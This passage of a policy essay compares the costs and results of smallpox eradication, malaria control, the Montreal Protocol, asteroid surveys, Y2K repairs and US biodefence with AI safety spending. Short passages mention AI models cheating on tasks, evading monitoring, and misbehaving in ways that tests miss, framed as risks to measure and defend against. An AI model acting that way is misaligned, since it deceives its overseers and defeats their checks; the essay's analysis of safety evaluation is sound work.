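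Warp Speed's methods best fit the parts of AI safety where a buyer can check the result. A government could promise to buy any auditing tool that finds nine out of ten planted faults in models the tool's makers have never seen, and let several teams compete to build it. It could not yet write a similar contract for keeping a superintelligent system safe, because nobody knows how to check that the supplier has delivered.

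## Smallpox and the ozone layer: large results from modest budgets

The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Operation Warp Speed all spent heavily to get a result sooner. Two international efforts, the campaign that eradicated smallpox and the Montreal Protocol, removed serious dangers with much less public money. The Montreal Protocol is a treaty that ended nearly all use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

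### How health workers ended smallpox

Smallpox killed an estimated 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967, although doctors had been vaccinating against it for more than 150 years. Member governments of the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed in 1959 to eradicate it, but they set aside no special money, and for years WHO had no more than six doctors working on it. In 1966 they voted, by a very narrow margin, to provide 2.4 million dollars a year for an intensified programme. In *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of WHO's official history (1988), Frank Fenner and colleagues call this sum tiny beside what rich countries were spending to keep smallpox out, but they think eradication would have failed without it.

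The programme had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a cheap two-pronged needle that made vaccination simple. WHO first planned to vaccinate most of the population in affected countries while improving the reporting of cases. In western and central Africa, staff then found that smallpox spread more slowly than most people had thought. Finding each outbreak quickly and vaccinating the people around it proved vital.

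Suppose each smallpox patient would infect five other people if nobody were immune. To stop the disease by mass vaccination, a district of a million people would need about 800,000 of them to be immune, so that each patient infected fewer than one other person on average. If the district had ten outbreaks, vaccinating 500 people around each would instead take only 5,000 doses. This approach depends on finding nearly every case, which was feasible because smallpox caused an unmistakable rash and people without symptoms did not pass it on.

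Seventeen of the 21 countries in the African campaign were free of smallpox within two years. Eradication was harder in Asia, where tens of thousands of health workers had to search for cases. The last natural outbreak was in Somalia in October 1977. WHO then sent independent scientists to check that the disease was gone, and declared it eradicated in May 1980.

### What eradication cost and saved

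Foreign donors and WHO spent 98 million dollars, and the affected countries about 200 million. That is roughly 2 billion dollars in today's money, only a little more than the nine foundations expect to give to AI safety in 2026 alone. Fenner and colleagues compare the programme's average annual cost with what smallpox was costing the world before it:

| | Million dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Lost economic output from deaths in developing countries, 1967 | 1,000 |
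| Prevention in rich countries, 1967 | 350 |
| Vaccination in developing countries, 1967 | 50 |
| Care of patients in developing countries, 1967 | 20 |
| Whole eradication programme, average for 1967 to 1979 | 23 |

The largest figure is an extrapolation from Indian data and could be very inaccurate. Even without it, the programme was a bargain, because developing countries were already spending more than twice its annual cost on vaccination. The United States spent about 150 million dollars in 1968 to protect itself from smallpox, which no longer occurred there. WHO said in 2020 that eradication had saved well over 1 billion dollars a year since 1980, according to Channels TV's *How We Eradicated Smallpox* (2020).

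For some dangers, such as smallpox, the best budget hardly depends on the stakes. If the disease had been ten times as deadly, the same vaccine and searches for cases would have ended it at about the same cost. After the last case, further spending on eradication would have achieved nothing.

Smallpox eradication cost little, but a few million dollars more would probably have been very well spent. Another chapter of the history, *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, describes a programme that first struggled to spend its money and then nearly ran out. In 1967 WHO's South-East Asia office spent only about $295,000 of its $815,000, although India had most of the world's reported cases. By 1969 most countries had started work and there was too little money. In February 1976, when Ethiopia had the only known cases, the programme's director, Donald Henderson, warned that funds for work there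 would run out by April or May.

### Why the malaria campaign failed

In 1955, WHO started a campaign to eradicate malaria. Smallpox was at first a minor concern by comparison, according to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*. The malaria campaign relied mainly on DDT, an insecticide that workers sprayed on the inside walls of houses once or twice a year to kill mosquitoes that rested there.

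The plan rested on a sound theory. The malaria parasite needs about ten days inside a mosquito before the mosquito can infect anyone. If 90 per cent of mosquitoes survive each day, 35 per cent live for ten days. If spraying lowers daily survival to 60 per cent, only 0.6 per cent live that long. Killing adult mosquitoes can therefore reduce transmission far more than halving the number that hatch would. After several years without transmission, few people would still carry the parasite, and spraying could stop.

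But some mosquitoes were already becoming resistant to DDT. The first cases appeared in Greece in 1951, and supporters of the campaign used them as a reason to hurry. *Successful malaria elimination strategies require interventions that target changing vector behaviours* explains that other mosquitoes avoided the poison by feeding outdoors and staying away from walls, so they survived and bred. By 1960 researchers had also confirmed that some malaria parasites were resistant to chloroquine, one of the main drugs.

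Malaria was also harder to find than smallpox, because many infected people have no clear symptoms and health workers need blood tests to detect them. A country that stopped spraying therefore had to keep watching for new cases, perhaps for decades. Sri Lanka, which WHO had considered a model, missed four years of warning signs before a large epidemic in 1968 and 1969. The United States had provided more than 85 per cent of WHO's special malaria fund, but stopped contributing in 1963. In 1969 WHO's member governments accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria soon.

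WHO's management of the malaria campaign made these problems worse. In *Some Lessons for the Future from the Global Malaria Eradication Programme (1955–1969)*, Nájera, González-Silva and Alonso (2011) blame the belief that experts already knew all they needed to know. WHO discouraged local changes to the plan, and research on malaria shrank. The smallpox programme did much better because it kept doing research and changed its methods as staff learned. Even with better management, though, the malaria campaign would have lacked a cheap vaccine and a visible symptom like the smallpox rash.

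By one count, the campaign eliminated malaria from 37 countries, while *The Global Health System* reports considerable success in 25, mostly islands and relatively rich countries. Elimination has also proved more stable than experts expected, according to *A sticky situation*. But because the campaign failed to reach its global goal, some aid agencies then refused to pay for any other eradication programme, including the one against smallpox.

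AI safety may resemble malaria control more than smallpox eradication. If developers train away only the bad behaviour that their tests detect, the resulting systems may still behave badly in ways the tests miss, much as spraying walls with DDT favoured mosquitoes that avoided landing on them. New models also keep appearing, so a method that works on today's systems might need replacing within a year or two. If so, a steady budget would be more useful than a single large campaign.

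### How the Montreal Protocol worked

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage crops and cause skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which companies used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays, release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had confirmed that CFCs were causing the ozone hole over Antarctica. Every country has since ratified it.

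The treaty set binding limits on how much of these chemicals each country could produce and consume. It originally required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs, then halve it by the late 1990s. As the evidence grew and substitutes improved, governments replaced the halving with a complete phase-out by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010. Weak early limits made the treaty easier to accept, and regular meetings gave governments a way to tighten them.

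The treaty also dealt with countries that might have preferred to stay outside and let others pay. Members had to stop trading CFCs with non-members, and to stop importing products such as refrigerators that contained them. A country has a reason to join when

$$b + t(n) + f > c$$

where $c$ is its cost of giving up CFCs, $b$ is the benefit it gets from its own cuts, $t(n)$ is the trade it would lose by staying outside when $n$ other countries are members, and $f$ is any payment it receives for joining. For a small country, $b$ is close to zero, because its own emissions hardly affect the ozone layer. But $t(n)$ grows as more countries join, so each new member gives the remaining ones a stronger reason to follow.

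Industry accepted the limits partly because it could sell the replacements. Chemical companies had little reason to develop costlier substitutes while CFCs remained legal and cheap, but the treaty guaranteed a market for the substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. Hydrofluorocarbons, which were among the substitutes, do not harm ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. A 2016 amendment commits countries to reducing their use by 80 per cent by 2047, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026).

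### Who paid to protect the ozone layer

In 1991 governments set up the Multilateral Fund to cover developing countries' extra costs of complying with the Montreal Protocol, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a new gas. The Fund has given 4.5 billion dollars to 10,584 projects in 144 countries, according to the Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. That averages about 130 million dollars a year, less than Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2024.

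The Fund's budget has grown as its work has moved from CFCs to HFCs. Governments provided a record 965 million dollars for 2024 to 2026. The treaty's technical panel estimated that the Fund would need 1.2 to 1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam’s emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that governments agreed on only 695 million, though this could be a misprint of the earlier 965 million.

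Protecting the ozone layer cost far more than the Fund spent, and companies and their customers bore most of that cost through new equipment and higher prices. *Global Benefits and Costs of the Montreal Protocol* (1997), a study for Canada's environment ministry, put the worldwide cost at 235 billion dollars between 1987 and 2060, about fifty times the Fund's grants so far. It put the benefits at 459 billion dollars from less damage to crops, fisheries and materials, before counting any effect on health. These are forecasts made early in the phase-out, so the figures are approximate.

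The Fund's grants may also lead companies to spend more of their own money. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), which runs some of its projects, says that Brazilian manufacturers have begun converting whole product lines without further grants. However, UNIDO has an interest in saying so, and this example concerns HFCs, which don't deplete the ozone layer.

The health benefits are probably very large. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, said that the treaty saves 2 million people a year from skin cancer (Los Angeles Times, *Ozone layer is slowly healing, with the hole to be mended*, 2023). This figure refers to cases, not deaths, and relies on a model of what would have happened without the treaty.

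### How far the ozone layer has recovered

Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls, but the chemicals already in the air take decades to disappear. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP publish a scientific assessment every four years. In the 2022 edition, they projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continued, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full edition is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

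The hole still varies greatly with the weather. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, but in 2026 it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, at 10.5 million square miles. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) quotes Paul Newman, a NASA ozone researcher, who estimates that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

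An exemption in the treaty could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. Governments exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because they expected production to fall and only about 0.5 per cent to escape. Instead, use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent now escapes, according to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Rules on AI would probably need exemptions too, for example for small models or research, and regulators would have to check whether the exemptions stayed harmless.

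### Regulation in place of public spending on AI safety

Smallpox eradication was cheap for everyone, whereas the ozone treaty was cheap for taxpayers but cost hundreds of billions of dollars in total. The treaty is therefore not evidence against calculations like Jones's, which estimate how much a society should give up to reduce a risk, regardless of who pays. It does suggest that much of the money for reducing a risk need not come from a public or charitable safety budget.

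A similar rule for AI could require Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend on safety the equivalent of 1 per cent of their planned capital spending for 2026. That would raise about 7.4 billion dollars, four times what the nine foundations expect to give. Regulation looks especially promising where developers leave existing safety methods unused.

Some people would regulate or halt AI development before funding more safety research. The ozone treaty gives them some support, because governments acted before the science was complete and the treaty's limits led companies to develop better substitutes. If governments had only funded research, companies might have kept selling CFCs for many more years.

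But CFCs were much easier to regulate than AI. Governments could count the tonnes each factory produced, and scientists could check the totals by measuring the air. KT Press notes that scientists still make such checks for HFC-23, an industrial by-product, and have found that reported emissions do not match what is in the atmosphere. There is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI system is. Regulators can count the compute a developer uses, but better methods keep increasing what a given amount of compute can do.

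CFCs also had good substitutes, and customers lost very little because a refrigerator with a different gas still keeps food cold. If the danger from AI comes from its capability, a safer system may have to be less useful, and companies and countries would have much more to gain by breaking the rules than they did with CFCs. Trade measures might help, since only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, but they would have to outweigh that larger gain.

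The main advantage of a halt over a safety standard is that it would not require anyone to know how to make advanced AI safe. But like malaria control, it would work only while governments kept it up. Before they could safely lift it, researchers would have to learn how to build such systems without causing a catastrophe, and somebody would have to pay for that work.

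## Asteroids and the Year 2000 bug: spending before any disaster

Spending on asteroid defence and on repairing the world's computers before the year 2000 came before any disaster, as spending to prevent an AI catastrophe must. Smallpox, by contrast, was already killing more than a million people a year when governments paid to eradicate it. NASA searched for the most dangerous asteroids on a few million dollars a year. The computer repairs cost hundreds of billions, and people still disagree about whether most of them were necessary.

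### The search for large asteroids

In 1992, at the request of Congress, a NASA workshop proposed an international search for asteroids and comets that might hit the Earth. The workshop's report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, puts the threshold for a global catastrophe at 1 to 2 kilometres across. An object of that size would explode with the force of about a million megatons of TNT and raise enough dust to cool the planet and ruin harvests. At the rate astronomers were then finding such objects, a full survey would have taken more than a century. The workshop recommended six new telescopes, which would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run. It expected them to cut the risk by up to 75 per cent over 25 years.

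Morrison recalled in *The Threat of Near-Earth Asteroids* (2002) that few people outside one congressional committee took much interest at the time. NASA never built the six telescopes. Search projects had to compete with other astronomy on scientific merit, and together received $1 million to $1.5 million a year. NASA's Carl Pilcher told Congress in 1998 that the projects were finding objects at barely a tenth of the necessary rate (testimony reprinted in NASA's *Study to Determine the Feasibility of Extending the Search for Near-Earth Objects*, 2003).

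NASA then adopted the goal of finding 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometre across by 2008. It raised spending to more than 3 million dollars a year, much of it for better cameras and software on existing telescopes, including some owned by the Air Force. Pilcher thought this was nearly enough. Astronomers passed 90 per cent by 2011, about three years late.

### What a search is worth

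The basic calculation multiplies how often an impact happens by how many people it would kill. In 1992 scientists thought that a globally destructive impact happened about once in a million years and might kill a billion people:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 1{,}000 \text{ deaths a year}$$

The figure of 1,000 deaths a year is an average over a very long time, since nobody dies from asteroids in a normal year. Officials can use it to compare asteroids with dangers that kill people every year.

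For the 2003 study, NASA's team repeated the calculation for each size of asteroid, assuming a world population of 6 billion. It then estimated what share of each size would still be undiscovered in 2008.

| Typical diameter | One impact every | Share of humanity killed | Expected deaths a year, before any search | Share undiscovered in 2008 | Expected deaths a year, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
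| 1.6 km | 3.3 million years | 10% | 185 | 25% | 45 |
| 2.0 km | 5.6 million years | 20% | 214 | 16% | 34 |
| 2.5 km | 9.7 million years | 30% | 187 | 5% | 9 |
| 3.2 km | 17 million years | 40% | 144 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 km or more | 13 million years | 50 to 90% | 281 | 0% | 0 |
| All sizes | | | 1,011 | | 88 |

The search lowers the estimated risk by more than nine tenths without deflecting any asteroids. Once astronomers can tell from an asteroid's orbit that it will miss the Earth for the next century, it no longer adds to the risk. The biggest asteroids are the easiest to see, so the search rules out the worst dangers first.

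Finding an asteroid that really is on course for the Earth saves lives only if somebody can deflect it. The yearly value of a search is therefore

$$f \times D \times C \times q \times v$$

where $f$ is the yearly chance of an impact, $D$ the number of people it would kill, $C$ the share of asteroids found, $q$ the chance that a deflection works and $v$ the value of a life. NASA's team in effect set $q$ to 1, because there would probably be decades in which to act. For $v$ it took an American value of about 7 million dollars and scaled it down to average world income, which gave 1.6 million.

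On those figures, preventing 923 expected deaths a year is worth about 1.5 billion dollars a year. If a deflection had only a 1 in 10 chance of working, the search would still be worth about 150 million dollars a year, roughly fifty times what NASA spent on it in 1998.

Scientists disagreed about how large an asteroid must be to disrupt the climate, so the estimate of 1,011 deaths could have been anywhere from 322 to 3,065. This hardly mattered, because the search cost so little that it passed the test even at the low end. A survey costing a billion dollars a year would have passed only at the high end.

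### Smaller asteroids and a larger bill

The 2003 study was mainly about what to do after the first search. NASA's team estimated that the remaining asteroids would still affect about 293 people a year on average. Smaller impacts on land accounted for 17 per cent of this figure, tsunamis for 53 per cent and the large asteroids not yet found for 30 per cent. The team recommended finding 90 per cent of the potentially hazardous objects larger than 140 metres, which would take 7 to 20 years and cost between 236 and 397 million dollars.

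If a life is valued at 1.6 million dollars, removing 90 per cent of that risk would be worth about 420 million dollars a year. That estimate is too high, because the tsunami figure counts everyone in the flooded area, and the team thought perhaps a tenth of them would die. Correcting for this lowers the benefit to about 220 million dollars a year, so a completed survey would still repay its cost within two years.

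The return on further spending had still fallen steeply. The first search cut the expected death toll by more than 900 a year and cost a few million dollars annually, while the next would cut it by fewer than 300 a year and cost several hundred million dollars in total.

Congress adopted the 140-metre target in the George E. Brown, Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act of 2005, with a deadline of 2020. The law also required NASA to recommend a survey method, propose a budget, and analyse how to divert an object on a collision course. Money for a dedicated space telescope came much later. Scientists think there are about 25,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres and have found fewer than half, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*.

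The telescope, NEO Surveyor, is now due for launch in September 2027. It will detect asteroids by their heat instead of reflected sunlight, so it can find dark ones, and it can look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground. In 2024 it accounted for 255.7 million of the 296.7 million dollars the United States spent on planetary defence, according to NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025).

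The White House requested 266.3 million dollars for NEO Surveyor for 2026, and Congress provided 300 million, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. In May 2026 a House committee recommended another 283.7 million for 2027, in a bill that would cut NASA's science budget by 17 per cent (Villafranca 2026, *FY2027 Appropriations Update*). The amounts for these three years alone total about 840 million dollars, more than twice the highest 2003 estimate for a whole survey, before allowing for inflation. NASA expected its planetary defence budget to fall to 81 million by 2028, when the telescope should be in space.

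The calculation helped to set the goal, but it did not determine when Congress would fund it. The Space Review reported that, at a hearing on planetary defence, Congressman George Whitesides still thought it reasonable to ask whether NASA should spend more, given the "catastrophic risk to our country and civilization".

### Testing a deflection

NASA first tested deflecting an asteroid in September 2022, when it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres across that orbits a larger one. The mission cost about 325 million dollars. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour, far more than the minimum NASA had set for success.

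Deflection depends heavily on early warning. An asteroid whose speed changes by 2 centimetres a second will be about 6,300 kilometres from its original path after ten years, roughly the Earth's radius. With one year's warning, the change in speed would have to be ten times as large. DART changed the speed of Dimorphos by about a quarter of a centimetre a second, and an asteroid a kilometre across would be about 240 times as heavy as Dimorphos. DART therefore raises $q$ mainly for the smaller asteroids that NASA is now looking for. Deflecting the largest ones would take many such spacecraft, a much heavier one or a nuclear explosion.

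### Why a small budget was enough

Scientists could estimate the danger from asteroids. Craters on the Moon record past impacts, and telescopes show how many asteroids of each size remain. Astronomers could also estimate how many they had missed. If a telescope records 100 large asteroids in a year and 80 of them are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is about 80 per cent complete.

The first step was also only to search for asteroids. Building a defence against every possible asteroid would have been enormously expensive, but nobody needed one unless the search found an asteroid heading for Earth. Each finding stayed valid, because asteroids do not change course in response to a search.

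The nearest equivalent in AI safety is testing models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, which costs little compared with the sums Jones considers. It is sensible to fund early for the same reason. But testers have to start again with each new model, and they have no figure for $f$.

### The Year 2000 fault

In the 1950s and 1960s computer memory was so expensive that programmers stored years as two digits, with 65 for 1965. They expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*. Many of these programs were still running in the 1990s. A program that calculated age by subtracting the year of birth would give minus 50 in 2000 for somebody born in 1950. Other programs would treat a new bill as a century overdue.

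Each repair was usually simple. Programmers could expand the year to four digits, or have the program treat 00 to 29, for example, as 2000 to 2029 and 30 to 99 as 1930 to 1999. The work was expensive because organisations had to find and change every date in millions of lines of code, then test the result. A widely used estimate was a dollar a line. Engineers also worried about the chips built into factory controls, medical devices and power stations, which were harder to inspect.

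The Year 2000 deadline was certain, unlike the arrival of dangerous AI, but the scale of the damage was uncertain. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* quotes Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the special committee, as saying in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect a "bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession.

Estimates of the cost vary a good deal, and the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) collects the main ones:

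| Who made the estimate | United States (billion dollars) | World (billion dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | 8.34, federal government only | |
| Commerce Department | about 100 | |
| International Data Corporation, a research firm | 134 | 320 |
| Gartner Group, a research firm | 150 to 225 | |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | | 500 |

The Commerce Department's figure for spending on the Year 2000 bug is about 0.2 per cent of American output from 1995 to 1999. Some of that money replaced old systems that organisations would have had to replace anyway, so the extra cost was lower.

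### How the work got done

Most of the money came from companies, and governments mainly pushed them to spend it. The Senate committee held 35 hearings and wrote hundreds of letters, which helped move the problem from technical staff to senior managers. The Securities and Exchange Commission reminded companies that the laws against misleading investors covered their readiness for 2000, and took action against brokers who failed to report their own readiness. Auditors questioned their clients, insurers excluded date failures from policies, and lawyers warned directors that shareholders and customers might sue.

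Fear of lawsuits also made companies reluctant to tell one another what they knew. Congress responded in 1998 by limiting the liability of companies that disclosed information in good faith, and in 1999 it passed a law to discourage frivolous suits. Industry associations then published lists of which products worked and which did not. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), set up under the United Nations with World Bank money, did similar work between countries.

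### Whether the repairs were needed

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The Senate committee concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary. It based this on testimony and research from 1998 and early 1999, so it was in effect judging that the decision to spend had been reasonable at the time. The committee had also urged people for two years to spend the money, so it was unlikely to conclude that they had wasted it.

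Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Stephen Horn, who led the House inquiry, said company boards would never have let managers squander hundreds of millions of dollars. He considered this independent proof that the spending was needed. But the boards were under pressure from the same regulators and lawyers as everyone else. Directors risked little by approving needless repairs and might have lost far more by refusing repairs that proved necessary.

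The engineers have better evidence, from systems that nobody had repaired, that the fault was real and that repairs prevented failures. Shops that had not installed a free update to their payment software charged customers twice. A small trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade could not open its accounts. About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down because they read the date as 1900, and an American intelligence satellite system failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time.

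Most of these failures were small, though, and people fixed them quickly. The repairs themselves caused some of the trouble. A Florida county sent out 20,000 utility bills a month late after its changes went wrong, and updated software filled the Milwaukee telephone directory's government pages with errors.

The Australian economist John Quiggin makes the best-known case against the spending on the Year 2000 bug. Countries that did little, and small firms that mostly ignored the problem, fared about as well as those that had checked everything. He concludes that most organisations could have waited and repaired systems as they failed. The Senate committee also found the low level of disruption abroad "somewhat surprising". Italy, Spain and Russia had spent less per person than the United States but had no disaster.

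There are several explanations besides waste:

- The United States had a quarter of the world's computers, and its systems were more closely connected, so it had more to repair.
- Countries that started late used tools and lists of faults that others had paid for, and did much of their work in the last two months of 1999.
- Multinational companies repaired their own systems abroad and pressed local suppliers to do the same.
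- Many organisations put extra staff on duty, switched to manual operation, or turned their computers' clocks back as a temporary fix.

Shared fixes matter most to the argument. When a software company corrects a program, even customers who spent nothing on the problem can install the correction, so comparing big and small spenders misses most of the benefit. Few governments had really done nothing, either. About 120 countries sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the subject in December 1998, and perhaps half did not know why they were there. By June 1999, nearly all of the more than 170 countries at the second meeting had started serious national programmes.

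The same facts also support Quiggin's argument. If a country could start in 1999, borrow the fixes and do well, plenty of the earlier work elsewhere was unnecessary or far too expensive. The small chips are the clearest example. In late 1998 experts expected 2 to 3 per cent of them to fail, but by the end of 1999 tests pointed to 0.001 per cent, or 10 failures per million chips instead of at least 20,000.

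Banks, telephone companies and governments probably needed to repair their central systems, where many simultaneous failures could have spread. Checking every minor device was probably a waste. For the whole 100 billion dollars to break even, the repairs had to prevent losses equal to about 1 per cent of a year's American output, or roughly 12 per cent of a month's. They may have done so, but nobody has shown that they did.

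### Why a quiet result proves so little

A prevented disaster leaves no trace, so a success looks just like needless spending. Suppose that somebody thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a danger is real, and that repairs would prevent the disaster nine times out of ten if it is. The repairs go ahead and nothing happens. The chance that the danger was real is now

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 47\%$$

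Both sides learned almost nothing from the result, so they can keep the opinion they started with. If nobody had made repairs, and a real danger would then have caused a disaster nine times out of ten, a quiet New Year would have cut the chance that the danger was real to 9 per cent. Quiggin was therefore right to look at the places that did least, even though other people's repairs had protected many of them.

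A safety programme for AI would lead to the same dispute if no catastrophe followed. The asteroid search largely avoided it because NASA's goal was to find a known number of objects, so astronomers could check their progress without waiting for an impact.

### Evidence to collect in advance

Organisations making Year 2000 repairs could have gathered much better evidence at little cost by copying a random sample of unrepaired systems, setting the clocks forward and recording what broke, how badly and how long it took to fix. If 2 per cent of chips were going to fail, a random sample of 300 would have had less than a 1 in 400 chance of containing no failures. A few hundred tests in 1997 might have shown that fears about chips were greatly exaggerated. One sample would not have settled everything, because chips differ and a rare failure in a power station matters more than a common one in a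 video recorder, but inspectors could have tested the critical types separately.

Organisations could also have deliberately left unrepaired some systems whose failure would do no harm, and compared them with repaired ones after the date changed. They would also have needed to report failures honestly. Official reports from 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, listed no incidents, although reliable news services had reported some there. Companies had no reason to publicise their own mistakes.

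AI developers can make the same comparisons with individual safety measures. Before adding one, they could predict how often a model would cheat on tasks, evade monitoring or help with an attack without it, then run copies with and without the measure through the same tests in a closed environment. If the unprotected copy behaved just as well, the money could go elsewhere. Comparing whole companies or countries would be less useful, because good safety methods spread between them, as Year 2000 software fixes did. These tests measure how well a method prevents failures that developers can safely provoke, but not how likely a catastrophe would be without it.

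## American biodefence after 2001: when protection adds to the danger

Biodefence, or protection against biological weapons, often requires researchers to keep and handle dangerous organisms to develop vaccines and treatments. More spending can therefore create more places where an accident or theft could start an outbreak. The asteroid search and the Year 2000 repairs, by contrast, may have cost more than necessary but were unlikely to cause the disasters that people feared.

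The United States expanded its biodefence quickly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. In September and October somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two senators and several media organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. About 10,000 more took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail centre stayed closed for over three years, according to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010).

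### How quickly spending rose

Federal spending on biodefence almost quadrupled in a year and by 2005 was seven times its 2001 level. The totals below come from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense* (2007). The research figures are for the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and come from NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005).

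| Fiscal year | All federal biodefence (million dollars) | Project BioShield's part of the total | Biodefence research at NIAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1,327 | | 42 |
| 2002 | 4,970 | | 187 |
| 2003 | 5,604 | | 1,162 |
| 2004 | 7,206 | 885 | 1,600 |
| 2005 | 9,509 | 2,469 | 1,658 |
| 2006 | 6,722 | 0 | 1,664 (estimate) |

Congress created Project BioShield in 2004 because companies had little reason to develop vaccines and drugs that only a government would buy. It set aside 5.6 billion dollars for such products over ten years.

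Even the 2005 total was only about 0.07 per cent of American output, close to Operation Warp Speed's share in 2020. But biodefence spending stayed high for much longer. *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (Sell and Watson, 2013) leaves out programmes that protect only the armed forces, but still reports spending of roughly 5.5 to 6 billion dollars in every year from 2006 to 2013, not counting BioShield. Its total for 2001 to 2014, including the president's request for the final year, is 78.8 billion dollars.

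According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, less than 2 per cent of this money went on stopping other countries and terrorists from getting biological weapons. *Avoiding the Plague*, an assessment by the defence think tank CSBA, concluded that the rapid increases in spending seemed to have involved a good deal of waste.

### The growth in laboratories

American laboratories that handle dangerous organisms work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for organisms that may spread through the air, and level 4 is for the most dangerous. For most of the 50 years before 2009, only two American organisations had level 4 laboratories. By June 2009 seven such laboratories were in operation, and the planned total was 13, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009).

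Level 3 laboratories multiplied faster. These figures cover organisations registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to keep "select agents", the organisms and toxins that the government regulates most strictly:

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
| Organisations running them | 150 | 242 |
| People cleared for access to select agents | 8,335 | 10,365 |
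| Inspectors, including contractors | 25 | 28 |
| Budget of the office that inspects them (million dollars) | 14.2 | 12.1 |

The number of laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to 49. GAO found no study of how the increase affected the quality of oversight.

The laboratory count may exaggerate the growth, because some organisations count each room and others count a whole suite as one. Registration rules also took full effect only in November 2003. The number of cleared people, which includes maintenance and security staff, rose by only 24 per cent. But laboratories without select agents did not have to register, so nobody knew how many level 3 laboratories the country had.

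### Who sent the anthrax letters

In February 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed their investigation of the 2001 anthrax attacks, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had planned and carried them out alone. Ivins had died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek charges, so no court ever tested the evidence.

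Ivins's alleged motive is especially uncomfortable for supporters of biodefence. He had worked on anthrax vaccines for more than 20 years, and the vaccine programme was failing. After the attacks, the Justice Department wrote, it was "suddenly rejuvenated". If the FBI is right, an employee of the biodefence programme caused the fear that led to its expansion.

Scientists have questioned part of the evidence. The FBI had used genetic tests to trace the spores to a flask in Ivins's laboratory. A National Academies committee agreed that the genetic similarities were consistent with this, but found that the FBI had not fully explored other explanations (*Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*, 2011). GAO added that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its results (*Anthrax*, 2014). Neither the committee nor GAO took a position on who was responsible.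 The Justice Department stood by its conclusion, which rested on much more than genetics, including Ivins's unexplained late hours in the laboratory just before the letters were posted. Experts, including many of Ivins's former colleagues, were still debating the case years later, according to the Associated Press (*GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed*, 2014).

The wider argument about laboratories does not depend on Ivins's guilt. The committee accepted that the anthrax in the letters was a strain that laboratories around the world kept for research, so the sender probably got it, directly or indirectly, from a laboratory.

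More people with access means more chances of misuse. Suppose, for illustration, that each cleared person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing an agent in a given year. The yearly chance that at least one person does so is then 8 per cent with 8,335 people and nearly 10 per cent with 10,365. Better screening could offset this increase. A law passed in 2002 extended FBI background checks to everyone with access, but the checks were database searches for things like criminal convictions, and would miss a dangerous employee with a clean record.

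### When more protection stops helping

Suppose that without a biodefence programme there is a yearly chance $a$ of a serious attack or outbreak. The programme's laboratories add a further chance $h$, while its vaccines and other defences prevent a share $m$ of the harm from any outbreak, whatever its source. The programme reduces the expected harm only if

$$(1-m)(a+h) < a, \quad\text{which means}\quad h < \frac{m}{1-m}\,a$$

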